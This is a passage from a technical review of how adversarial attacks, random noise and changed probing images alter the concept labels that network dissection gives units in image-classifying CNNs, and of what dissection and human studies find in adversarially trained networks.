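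The same paper gives the signed averages that Bau and colleagues did not report. The researchers attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 50 steps of PGD and compared successful attacks with failed ones. When the attack succeeded, average activation fell by 33% in units important to the true class and rose by 33% in units important to the wrongly predicted class. The average for all other units changed by less than 1%. The fall in true-class units ranged from 18% to 63% across networks.

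When the attack failed, units important to the true class lost 48% of their average activation, more than when it succeeded. A network can evidently give the right answer despite such a loss. The successful attacks differed in the rise in activation of units for another class, which is consistent with the flatworm example. The comparison is imperfect because images that survive an attack probably differ from those that don't. Still, it is a reason not to treat a weakened detector as proof that the detector caused the error.

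Other studies support the idea that attacks promote units for the wrong answer. *CIFS* (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and sorted the units of the last layer before the classifier by their weight for the true class. According to *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), clean images mainly activate units that count toward the true class, while adversarial images tend to amplify those that count against it. Adversarial training makes the two patterns more alike, but about 150 units that count against the true class, out of 512 in the layer, remain much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

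*Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021) gives a less clear-cut example. When an attack turned a handwritten 0 into a 9, four units in one layer moved in the direction that separates real 0s from real 9s. None of them was among the most active units for either digit. Several other units changed a great deal without any apparent effect on the choice between 0 and 9. This suggests that a large change in a unit need not affect the classification, although one digit is weak evidence.

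Researchers have also built interactive tools for finding such cases. *Massif* (2020) and *Bluff* (2020) display the units that an attack excites or suppresses most, and *Bluff* can also compare weak attacks with strong ones. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranks the units of the last convolutional layer by vulnerability and shows their firing regions before and after PGD. With these tools, it would be easy to spot a bird unit whose firing region has moved to the background, but hard to tell how common such units are. No one seems to have repeated either of the two main experiments with IoU scores for the attacked images.

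### Class-selective units and robustness

If interpretable units are the most sensitive, a network with more of them might be expected to be easier to attack. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, found the opposite for a related property, class selectivity. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class as

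$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favorite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on birds and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. During training, they subtracted the network's mean selectivity, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$, from the loss. A positive $\alpha$ produces more selective units and a negative one less selective units.

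Networks with more selective units kept more of their accuracy under FGSM and PGD. Adversarial training with PGD also made units more selective, and stronger attacks during training increased the effect. But lower selectivity helped with ordinary image corruption, raising a ResNet-18's accuracy from 13.5% to 17.0%, averaged over 15 types of corruption.

These results are compatible with those of Xu and colleagues, who compared units within one network rather than whole networks. In a network with selective units, the classification of each image may depend on only a few units, and those few may still change most under attack. Leavitt and Morcos found that the effect of small pixel changes on a unit varied more from image to image in selective networks, and that attacks changed the early layers in fewer independent directions. They suggest that this gives an attacker less to exploit.

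Selectivity is also only a rough stand-in for concept alignment because, like the 2017 level-and-consistency score, it measures a preference for classes rather than concepts. The study measured accuracy under attack, not whether the selective units kept their preferences. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) likewise links robustness to features that respond to a single class, but its evidence comes from classifiers trained with wrong labels, not from attacked images.

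Networks also don't need selective units to classify images. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that training can reduce the mean selectivity of a ResNet-20 by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while changing accuracy by only 2%. This doesn't conflict with the ski-resort experiment, which removed units from a trained network that had learned to depend on them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity hardly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy, but does predict its importance to individual classes.

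Training units to match concepts does not by itself make them resist attacks. Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) reports that, in such models trained on photographs of birds, small pixel changes can manipulate the concept units and so cause misclassification. These attacks, however, target the concept units as well as the output.

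## How far unit labels move under random noise and other probing images

Even without an adversarial attack, random noise or a different set of ordinary photographs can change the label that network dissection gives a unit. The 2019 count of concept detectors had no noise control, so the best evidence on these changes comes from studies that tested the labels themselves.

### Random noise

Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to every image in Broden and repeated network dissection on a VGG-16 trained on photographs of places. They counted a unit as changed if its best-matching concept differed after the noise was added. The table gives the percentage of changed units in the seventh, tenth and thirteenth (last) convolutional layers. Noise levels are standard deviations for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.02 and 0.05 correspond to about 5 and 13 on the 0 to 255 scale.

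| Layer | Gaussian, 0.02 | Gaussian, 0.05 | Uniform, 0.05 | Bernoulli, 0.02 | Bernoulli, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 (7th) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| conv4_3 (10th) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| conv5_3 (13th) | 5.9 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 12.5 | 41.6 |

In the last layer, Gaussian noise changed the labels of 30 of the 512 units at the lower noise level and 91 at the higher one. Another table in the paper gives 31 and 90 for the same settings, so the totals seem to depend little on the draw of noise. In the seventh layer, even Bernoulli noise at 0.05 changed the labels of only 5 of 256 units.

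Noise may grow from layer to layer, as an adversarial perturbation does, which would explain part of this difference. The number of available labels may explain another part. Deep units usually match objects, while shallow units usually match colors and textures. Broden has 584 objects but only 58 colors and textures, so a deep unit has more plausible alternatives to its current label.

Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed the labels of 42% of units in the last layer, compared with 18% for Gaussian noise at the same nominal level. This gap is puzzling. A filter in the first layer of VGG-16 adds up 27 weighted pixel values, and sums of that many independent noise values have nearly the same distribution for both kinds of noise if the standard deviation is the same. The paper gives no formula for the Bernoulli noise, which may not have averaged to zero. For example, adding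 0.1 to a random half of the values and nothing to the rest gives a standard deviation of 0.05 but also brightens the whole image. Whatever the reason for the gap, its size shows that a study using noise as a control for an attack has to specify the noise exactly.

Perturbations designed to rename particular units succeed far more often than random noise of the same size.

According to the paper's abstract, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changes the concepts of up to 28% of neurons in deep layers. That figure is for MILAN, a method that uses neural networks to write a free-text description of the images that activate a unit most. The figure for network dissection at the same noise level is 6%. At a standard deviation of 0.05, Gaussian noise changed 41.8% of MILAN's descriptions, which happens to be close to the 41.6% of units whose network dissection labels changed under Bernoulli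 noise.

The two methods also differ in what counts as a change. MILAN can phrase the same idea in many ways, so Srivastava and colleagues compared the old and new descriptions with an automatic similarity score and counted a score of 0.642 or below as a change. They chose this threshold by judging 500 pairs of descriptions and balancing the two kinds of error. Some pairs below it are still close in meaning, so part of MILAN's 28% may be rewording. For example, "plants" and "green grass" score 0.49, and "blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" score 0.55.

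### Near-ties between concepts

Even a very narrow lead in IoU decides a unit's label. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels. Beds cover 2,000 pixels and overlap with the firing region on 200, while curtains cover 1,500 and overlap with it on 165. The two scores are

$$\frac{200}{1{,}000+2{,}000-200} = 0.0714 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{165}{1{,}000+1{,}500-165} = 0.0707$$

so the unit counts as a bed detector. Noise then shifts five of the firing pixels from beds to an unlabeled wall. The score for beds falls to 195/2,805 = 0.0695, and the unit becomes a curtain detector, although 99.5% of its firing region is where it was before.

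Near-ties of this kind occur in real networks. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that one unit in a ResNet-18 trained on places has an IoU of 0.069 for beds and 0.064 for curtains, and another has 0.057 for waterfalls and 0.049 for mountains.

Near-ties between concepts may explain some of the label changes in the noise experiment. When Srivastava and colleagues added Gaussian noise of 0.05 to only 20% of the images, 23 units in the last layer changed their label. Most of the pixels that enter each IoU were the same as before, so these units probably had a second concept that scored almost as high as the first. The number of units that changed label rose steadily with the share of noisy images, to 58 at 60%.

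Yan and colleagues show how strongly a label's reliability depends on the lead of the best concept over the second-best. Applied to IoU, their argument bounds the probability $p$ that dissection picks the wrong concept:

$$p \le 2|C|\, e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of candidate concepts, $\Delta$ is the lead in true IoU, and $n$ is the number of samples on which the unit fires, the concept is present, or both. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and a lead of 0.1, about 2,200 samples are enough to guarantee the right label with 95% probability. A lead of 0.005, as in the bed and curtain unit, requires about 860,000 samples, but Broden has only 63,305 images. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer samples will often be enough. But the required number grows with the inverse square of the lead, so some units will always be impossible to label reliably with any realistic probing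 set.

Labels that combine several concepts, such as "table or sink, and white", run into the same problem. There are too many combinations to try, so researchers usually build the label one concept at a time and keep only a few candidates at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, found a way to guarantee the best combination. The usual search had missed it for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. For those units, however, the best label raised the average IoU by only 0.002 to 0.004. There are far fewer single concepts than combinations, so ties between single concepts should be less common.

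### Different photographs, different labels

Changing the probing images can relabel more units than noise does. Ramaswamy and colleagues dissected the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18 twice, once with ADE20K (19,733 images, mostly of whole scenes) and once with Pascal (10,103 images, many of animals and vehicles), both of which are part of Broden. On both collections, 123 units passed the cut-off of 0.04. About half of these received very different labels (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its supplement).

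Seven units that detected pool tables on ADE20K detected airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and television monitors on Pascal. Even when a unit's label stayed the same, its score could change a lot. One boat unit had an IoU of 0.043 on ADE20K and 0.213 on Pascal, while a bed unit fell from 0.151 to 0.075.

A unit that responds to two concepts could produce such results if each collection brought out a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue against this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels on the same collection, so near-ties also account for few of the changes. But many of the low scores are exactly zero, and Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that IoU is always zero for a concept that the probing set lacks. One unit has an IoU of 0.279 with "bus" on Pascal and 0 on ADE20K, probably because ADE20K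 labels buses as "autobus". Such a zero does not show whether the unit responds to buses.

Still, the unit's best label on ADE20K was "tent", with an IoU of 0.042, so "autobus" cannot have scored higher. The rarity of a concept may explain such a drop. Suppose a unit responds more strongly to buses than to anything else, and its threshold is set so that it fires on 0.5% of the pixels in each collection. If buses cover 0.5% of the pixels, the unit can fire on buses alone and reach an IoU of 1. If they cover only 0.02%, nearly all the pixels it fires on lie outside buses, and its IoU cannot exceed 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The unit would lose its label without responding any differently to buses. Frequencies do differ this much between the two collections, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images.

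The effect of the probing images can be measured in a classifier's final layer, where each unit's correct label is known. Oikarinen and Weng tested their own labeling method, which uses a model trained on images and captions, on the final layer of a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. It gave the correct label for 95.0% of units with ImageNet validation images, 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with the small images of CIFAR-100. They also tested network dissection on the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places. It found the exact class name for 43.8% of the 267 units whose class has a label in Broden, although some of the other labels may have been near-synonyms.

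Photographs unlike the training images can produce a high score for a concept that seems irrelevant to the network's task. In La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), units in a ResNet-50 trained to classify bird species matched "pool table" on ADE20K with an IoU of 0.328, higher than the best unit for the concept "train" on the project page of Bau and colleagues. La Rosa and Gilpin regard such matches as artifacts. The match could also be left over from pretraining if the network started from ImageNet weights, as bird classifiers often do, because ImageNet has a pool table class.

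Unit labels depend on the masks as well as the images. The same paper labeled a ResNet-18 on ADE20K twice, first with masks drawn by people and then with masks from a segmentation model that can outline any object a user names. The two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts for the highest activations, compared with 70% to 91% for the lower ranges. The average IoU was similar, at 0.070 with the human masks and 0.079 with the model's. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "cdplayer" versus "videoplayer".

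Changing the activation threshold can also change a unit's label. Zhou and colleagues report that letting units fire on more than 0.5% of positions shifts their labels toward colors, textures and large regions, while a stricter threshold identifies fewer objects. If an attack weakens a unit's activations, keeping the threshold set on clean images is like using a stricter one, so the unit's label could change as well as its IoU.

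### Resampling the same photographs

Comparing ADE20K with Pascal is a severe test because the two collections show different things. Yan and colleagues used a milder test, labeling each unit on 100 bootstrap samples of Broden. Each sample omits about 37% of the images and repeats some of the others, but keeps roughly the same mix of scenes and objects.

| Network | Share of draws that give the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of draws |
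|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 |

For an average ResNet-50 unit, about one draw in five gives a label other than the usual one, even with no pixels changed. Labels are far less stable in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, where the average unit needs seven labels to cover 90% of the draws. The paper does not explain why. Nearly all the work on attacked units uses older networks, and if it were repeated on a ConvNeXt, it would be hard to tell what most units detected before the attack. ViT-B/16 has stable labels, but it is a vision transformer, so this result is of little help in judging convolutional networks.

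Another way to test a label is to check whether the unit responds to new pictures of the concept. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applied this test to 64 units in a late layer, using images from a web search, and confirmed a label if at least 80% of the pictures activated the unit. It confirmed 32 labels derived from the SUN2012 collection and 19 derived from ADE20K. The two groups of units came from different networks, so the difference may not be due to the image collections. The test is also lenient, since one confirmed unit responded to 95% of pictures of snowy mountains but also to 53% of other pictures.

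### Why these percentages cannot be subtracted from the losses under attack

In the 2019 count, VGG-16 lost four fifths of its detectors, while Gaussian noise changes the labels of 18% of units. These figures count different events, so subtracting the second from the first does not give the effect of the attack, as an example with four invented units illustrates.

| Unit | Original images | Altered images | Renamed | Lost as a detector |
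|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bed 0.071, curtain 0.070 | bed 0.069, curtain 0.070 | yes | no |
| 2 | bird 0.050, bed 0.010 | bird 0.030, bed 0.010 | no | yes |
| 3 | car 0.060, bus 0.030 | car 0.020, bus 0.030 | yes | yes |
| 4 | dog 0.021, cat 0.020 | dog 0.019, cat 0.020 | yes | no |

The noise experiment would count three of these units as changed, and the detector count would fall by two. Only the car unit contributes to both numbers. The dog unit was never a detector, but Srivastava and colleagues calculate their percentages over all units in the layer, including those below the cut-off. Such units probably change labels most easily, because many concepts have similarly low scores for them.

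The networks and the size of the image changes also differ. The VGG-16 in the 2019 count was trained on ImageNet classes, not places. The 2022 count included a VGG-16 trained on places, but its figures seem to cover several layers. The strength of the 2019 attack on Broden is unknown. Gaussian noise at 0.05 has a typical size of 13 on the 0 to 255 scale. That is more than three times the maximum for an attack with a bound of 4, but less than the maximum for a bound of 16.

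Gaussian noise of this size probably leaves most units with some of their original concept alignment, although it may push many weak detectors just below the cut-off. Only 18% of labels changed. If noise had reduced the IoU of most units to almost nothing, their new labels would have been random and far more would have changed. A proper comparison would measure each unit's IoU with its original concept on clean, noisy and attacked versions of the same photographs.

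## What dissection finds in adversarially trained networks

Network dissection gives little support to the idea that training a network to withstand attacks improves its object detectors. One group found fewer object detectors in robust networks than in ordinary ones, and the Tsinghua group found about as many. Dong and colleagues argued for the idea in 2017, and one might expect it to hold if attacks expose units that only seemed to detect objects. It became part of a wider belief that robust networks are easier for people to understand. In their 2020 survey of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues noted that much research relied on this belief although it still needed confirmation.

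### Fewer object detectors, more color detectors

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with adversarially trained ones. They trained the robust versions only on adversarial images, made with seven steps of PGD and an $L_2$ bound of 3, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this bound allows a root mean square change of about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, but an attack can change a few pixels much more and leave the rest unchanged.

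The robust networks correctly classified 22% to 36% of images under this attack, while the ordinary ones correctly classified less than 1%. But the robust networks were 17 to 26 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

The researchers then dissected both versions on clean images. They scored 1,152 units in five layers of AlexNet, 5,808 units in twelve layers of GoogLeNet and 3,904 units in five layers of ResNet-50. The table shows how the number of detectors in the robust version differs from the number in the ordinary one.

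| Category | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −28% | −20% |
| Part | not stated | −26% |
| Texture | +7% | +34% |
| Color | +117% | +102% |

ResNet-50 changed in the same direction. About 11% of the units in AlexNet, 15% in GoogLeNet and 10% in ResNet-50 moved from higher-level concepts to colors and textures, mostly in the deeper layers. The number of color detectors doubled from a small base, at least if the other networks resemble the ordinary ResNet-50, which had only 127 of them among its 3,904 units.

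The remaining object detectors also matched different objects. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs, 13 fewer for cats and 11 fewer for people, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift to simpler objects. Sky and ceilings are large and smooth, and a unit labeled "sky" may detect little more than an even patch of blue. Because the added sky and ceiling units offset some of the losses, the net fall of 28% understates how many detectors of things like dogs disappeared.

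In the robust AlexNet and GoogLeNet, neighboring weights within a filter differ less than in the ordinary versions, so the filters are smoother. In ResNet-50, this holds for the first layer but not for the average over all layers. When the researchers added random noise to images, the first-layer activation maps of the robust AlexNet stayed about as smooth as before, while those of the ordinary AlexNet became rougher. A smooth filter averages over neighboring pixels, so small changes in opposite directions cancel out. The same averaging would blur fine detail such as fur, which may be why dog and cat detectors became rarer.

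The result also fits the finding that texture and color labels were the hardest for attacks to change in ordinary networks. Adversarial training seems to produce more units of the kinds that attacks disturb least. But Chen and colleagues dissected the networks only on clean images, so it is unknown whether the remaining object detectors would still detect the same concepts under attack.

They also counted how many different concepts each unit matches with an IoU of at least 0.01, a quarter of the usual cut-off. Units in the robust AlexNet matched 22.43 concepts on average, compared with 26.07 in the ordinary one, and ResNet-50 showed a similar difference. They conclude that fewer kinds of input excite a robust unit, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to make it misfire. The count could also fall if units became slightly worse at detecting every concept, without becoming more specialized.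 For example, if a unit matches three concepts with IoU values of 0.05, 0.012 and 0.011, and all three values drop by 15%, only two remain above 0.01. Average IoU values for both networks would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

### Texture units in networks that classify by shape

The robust networks recognize images by shape, even though they have more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Chen and colleagues tested them on 1,200 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among the images that a network assigned to one of these two classes, they calculated how often it chose the shape.

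| Network | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% | 65% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 70% |

Such a percentage could rise just because a network has become worse at recognizing textures. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity by measuring accuracy separately on images stripped of texture and on images cut into shuffled pieces. Their shape scores for 43 classifiers still correlate strongly with those from images whose shape and texture conflict. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests, using only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 4% to 22% on silhouettes and lowered it from 58% to 34% on photographs cut into squares and rearranged. The robust networks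 thus became somewhat better at using shape and somewhat worse at using texture.

To find out how texture units could serve shape recognition, the researchers removed one unit at a time and counted how many images with conflicting shape and texture cues the network then classified differently. One unit in the fourth layer of the ordinary AlexNet is labelled "spiralled", which Broden lists as a texture. The images that excite the unit most include car wheels and clocks. Removing it changed the network's classification of 18 images it had classified by shape and 22 it had classified by texture. On average, removing a texture unit affected almost twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions in the ordinary AlexNet, but about equal numbers of each in the robust AlexNet.

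Broden's categories describe the labeled images, not what a unit contributes to the network. Broden has no concept for circles, so a unit that responds to round shapes such as wheels gets the nearest available label, in this case a texture. Similarly, the units in the robust AlexNet that best match "striped" respond to single edges in the first layer, vertical bars in the second, and grids or zebras in the fifth. Outlines are made of edges, so a network could have many "striped" units and still rely on shape. Chen and colleagues recommend relabeling Broden's categories and adding simple patterns such as single lines and silhouettes.

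Object labels can also mislead when a unit labeled as an object detector responds to a texture. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the ordinary AlexNet, labeled "cobwebbed", helps the network recognize animals by their fur. Removing it changed 17 texture decisions but only 3 shape decisions. A unit that responded to dog fur could be labeled "dog", because fur covers most of a dog. If many dog detectors in ordinary networks work this way, robust networks could lose them without becoming worse at detecting whole dogs. Their loss would even support the suspicion that some object detectors never detected objects, although no one seems to have checked this unit by unit.

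A network trained without adversarial images shows the same combination. Chen and colleagues dissected a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on pictures with randomly altered textures. It classified by shape in 81% of cases and had more color and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the ordinary ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on normal photographs, it classified by texture in 80% of cases, and many object and part detectors returned. The shift in detectors may therefore come from training on images with unreliable texture, which adversarial perturbations are only one way to produce.

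### Why the Tsinghua networks kept their object detectors

In 2019, Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training left the share of object detectors on clean images nearly unchanged. Both groups found more texture detectors. The table compares the two experiments.

| | Chen and colleagues | Dong and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 |
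| Training images | adversarial only | clean and adversarial |
| Attack in training | PGD, seven steps, $L_2$ bound of 3 | FGSM, one step, bound not stated |
| Penalty for changed activations | no | yes |
| Accuracy lost on clean images | 17 to 26 points | 6 to 12 points |
| Layers scored | 5 to 12 | apparently only the last |
| Change in object detectors | −28%, −20%, fewer | −5%, −11%, 0% |
| Change in texture detectors | +7%, +34%, more | +56%, +51%, +68% |

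The choice of layers cannot easily explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that deeper layers lost the most object detectors, so scoring only the last layer should have made the loss in the Tsinghua networks look larger. The Tsinghua group's 2022 count, which probably covers several layers, is even further from Chen's result, with 7% to 28% more object detectors on clean images in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones.

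The cut-off is a more likely explanation. Chen and colleagues gave each unit the label with the highest IoU, and they don't mention a minimum. Suppose a unit in an ordinary network scores 0.03 for dogs and 0.02 for stripes, and its counterpart in the robust network scores 0.02 for dogs and 0.05 for stripes. Without a cut-off, the robust network has lost an object detector and gained a texture detector. With the usual cut-off of 0.04, it has only gained a texture detector, because the ordinary network's unit scored too low to count. The Tsinghua figures show this kind of gain in ResNet-18, where the share of units that detect any concept rose from 57.5% to 69.8% while the share of object detectors stayed the same. The new texture detectors did not have to replace object detectors, as they would if every unit had a label.

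Differences in training probably matter too. Chen and colleagues' networks lost more accuracy on clean images, which suggests that training changed them more. Seven steps of PGD find stronger perturbations than one step of FGSM with the same bound, and training on adversarial images alone removes any pressure to keep units that are useful only on clean ones. But among the Tsinghua networks, those that lost more accuracy didn't consistently lose more detectors. ResNet-18 lost the most accuracy (12 points) but no object detectors, while VGG-16 lost the least accuracy (6 points) but the largest share of its object detectors.

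Fine-tuning a trained network, instead of training from scratch, might also preserve its detectors. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks in 2017, but they don't say in their 2019 paper whether they did so again. Chen and colleagues used 90 passes through the training data and a high initial learning rate, a schedule typical of training from scratch. But fine-tuning doesn't always preserve detectors, as the ResNet-50 trained on altered textures shows.

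The penalty for changed activations is harder to judge. It could protect a bird detector that would otherwise be easy to disturb, but it doesn't require a unit's response to match a concept, and a unit that responded to nothing would incur no penalty.

Some of the difference may be due to chance. In the Tsinghua count, the last layer of AlexNet, the only architecture both groups tested, had 44 object detectors before adversarial training and 42 after. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights would probably also differ by a few detectors. Neither paper reports such a comparison, so it is unclear how large a change has to be before adversarial training is the likely cause. The losses Chen reports in AlexNet and GoogLeNet involve many more units, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

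A direct test would train one architecture from scratch and by fine-tuning, each with and without the penalty, then dissect the same layers of every version using the same cut-off. Until that is done, the safer conclusion is that adversarial training increases the number of texture detectors, and that its effect on object detectors depends on details of the training or the scoring.

### Do people find robust units easier to understand?

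A unit could be easy to understand without matching any concept in Broden, so experiments with people usefully complement dissection. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 84 random units from each of nine networks, including an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 30 participants per unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more.

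When the examples were natural photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and the researchers found no practically relevant difference between networks. They had set the threshold for practical relevance at 10 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out a small advantage for the robust network.

The robust ResNet-50 had a clear advantage when the examples were synthetic. A program makes these images by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation. This is nearly the same procedure as an attack on a unit, and in an ordinary network it tends to produce patterns that mean nothing to a person. A robust network has fewer directions in which tiny changes have large effects, so the program has to produce something more recognizable. The advantage may therefore come from more recognizable images rather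 than more interpretable units. Even for the robust network, natural photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. Its scores correlate with the human results at 0.98 for whole networks and 0.80 for single units. Among 835 networks, the robust ResNet-50 appears to rank slightly below the ordinary one. Chen's results make this somewhat surprising, because the researchers suspect that simple detectors of colors and shapes are the easiest for people to understand. One possible reason is that the shift to simpler concepts is small. If a tenth of the units shifted and each became 10 percentage points easier, the network's average would rise by only one point.

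The two-choice test also has a flaw that makes small differences between networks unreliable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could often find the answer by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. No one seems to have measured this baseline for the robust ResNet-50. If it were five points lower than for the ordinary network, equal test scores would hide a real advantage for the robust network.

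Colin and colleagues propose asking people to click on the place in a new image where they expect a response, so that people cannot answer by ruling out a wrong option. The researchers used this test on six vision transformers, and on combinations of units rather than single ones. The same test on single units in robust and ordinary convolutional networks would come closer to what IoU measures, because it depends on where a unit responds as well as whether it does.

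Robust networks still classify some images very differently from people, although human-like units might also lead to human-like decisions. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average had to be about 50%, since exactly one of the two classifiers matches a person's choice on each image, but no single classifier did much better than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures describe whole networks, so they don't show which units,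 if any, are responsible for the gap.

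## Experiments that look at combinations of units

A network can also represent a concept through a weighted combination of units. Researchers call such a combination a direction because its weights define a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The weighted sum of the units' activations measures how strongly an image contains the concept. If a network spreads concepts over many units in this way, scores for single units can miss damage or suggest damage where there is none.

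Suppose the direction for birds combines two units with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and both have an activation of 5 on a picture of a bird. The weighted sum is 7. If an attack raises the first unit to 9 and lowers the second to 2, both change by more than half, but the sum is still 7. The sum can also change a lot when each unit changes only slightly. Suppose the direction for beds gives 50 units a weight of 0.1 and another 50 a weight of −0.1. On a picture of a bed, the activations are 2.2 in the first group and 2.0 in the second, for a sum of 1. An attack that brings all 100 units to 2.1 changes none of them by more than 5%, but the sum drops to 0.

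Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended network dissection to such combinations. They apply a threshold to each unit's activation map, as dissection does, and then learn the weights $w_k$ with which the units together best mark a concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so IoU scores for units and combinations are comparable. One could learn the weights on clean images and then score the same combination on attacked ones, but the studies of attacked images described below use other measures.

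### Disturbance that grows with depth

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, studied five ImageNet networks (VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50). They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes (four kinds of vehicle, horses, zebras, oranges and bananas). For each network, they used each of three attacks (BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner) to perturb every photograph toward each of the other seven classes, producing 42,000 adversarial images in total. They also added an adversarial patch, a small visible pattern designed to make networks classify images as bananas, to 400 photographs. Their description of the attacks doesn't give the perturbation bound.

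The cosine similarity between the activations for a clean image and for its attacked version, measured at four depths in each network, fell with depth in every network. The decline became steeper toward the end of the network. In the last layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the similarity fell to about 0.2 under BIM and PGD. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a smaller effect. The patch disturbed the early layers about as much as BIM and PGD, but its effect grew more slowly and ended near that of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

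A cosine similarity of 0.2 means that the change is at least 98% as large as the original activations (both measured as the square root of the summed squares). Some units must therefore have changed greatly, but they need not be the ones that detect what the image shows. In an extreme case, an attack could produce the same similarity by leaving all the original activations in place and adding activations about five times as large in other units. Every bird unit would then still respond to the bird as before. Cosine similarity also stays the same if all the activations in the layer shrink by the same factor.

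*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports a related pattern in a ResNet-18, measured with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. The table gives the average number of active features.

| Part of the network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
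|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD images activate 12% more features than clean images at the start of the network and 179% more at the end, while for FGSM the excess shrinks from 28% to 2%. As with counts of detectors, the totals can be similar even when different features are active. The jump under PGD may come partly from the autoencoder, which could use many features to represent activations unlike those it was trained on.

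Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether such descriptions capture what makes an attack work. In a vision transformer, they replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's description of them. On images that had fooled the network, accuracy rose from 0% to only 1% or 2% in three of the four layers tested, and to 11% in the last. The autoencoder's features therefore capture most of what misleads this network. Random noise left accuracy at 98%.

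### Finding concepts without labels

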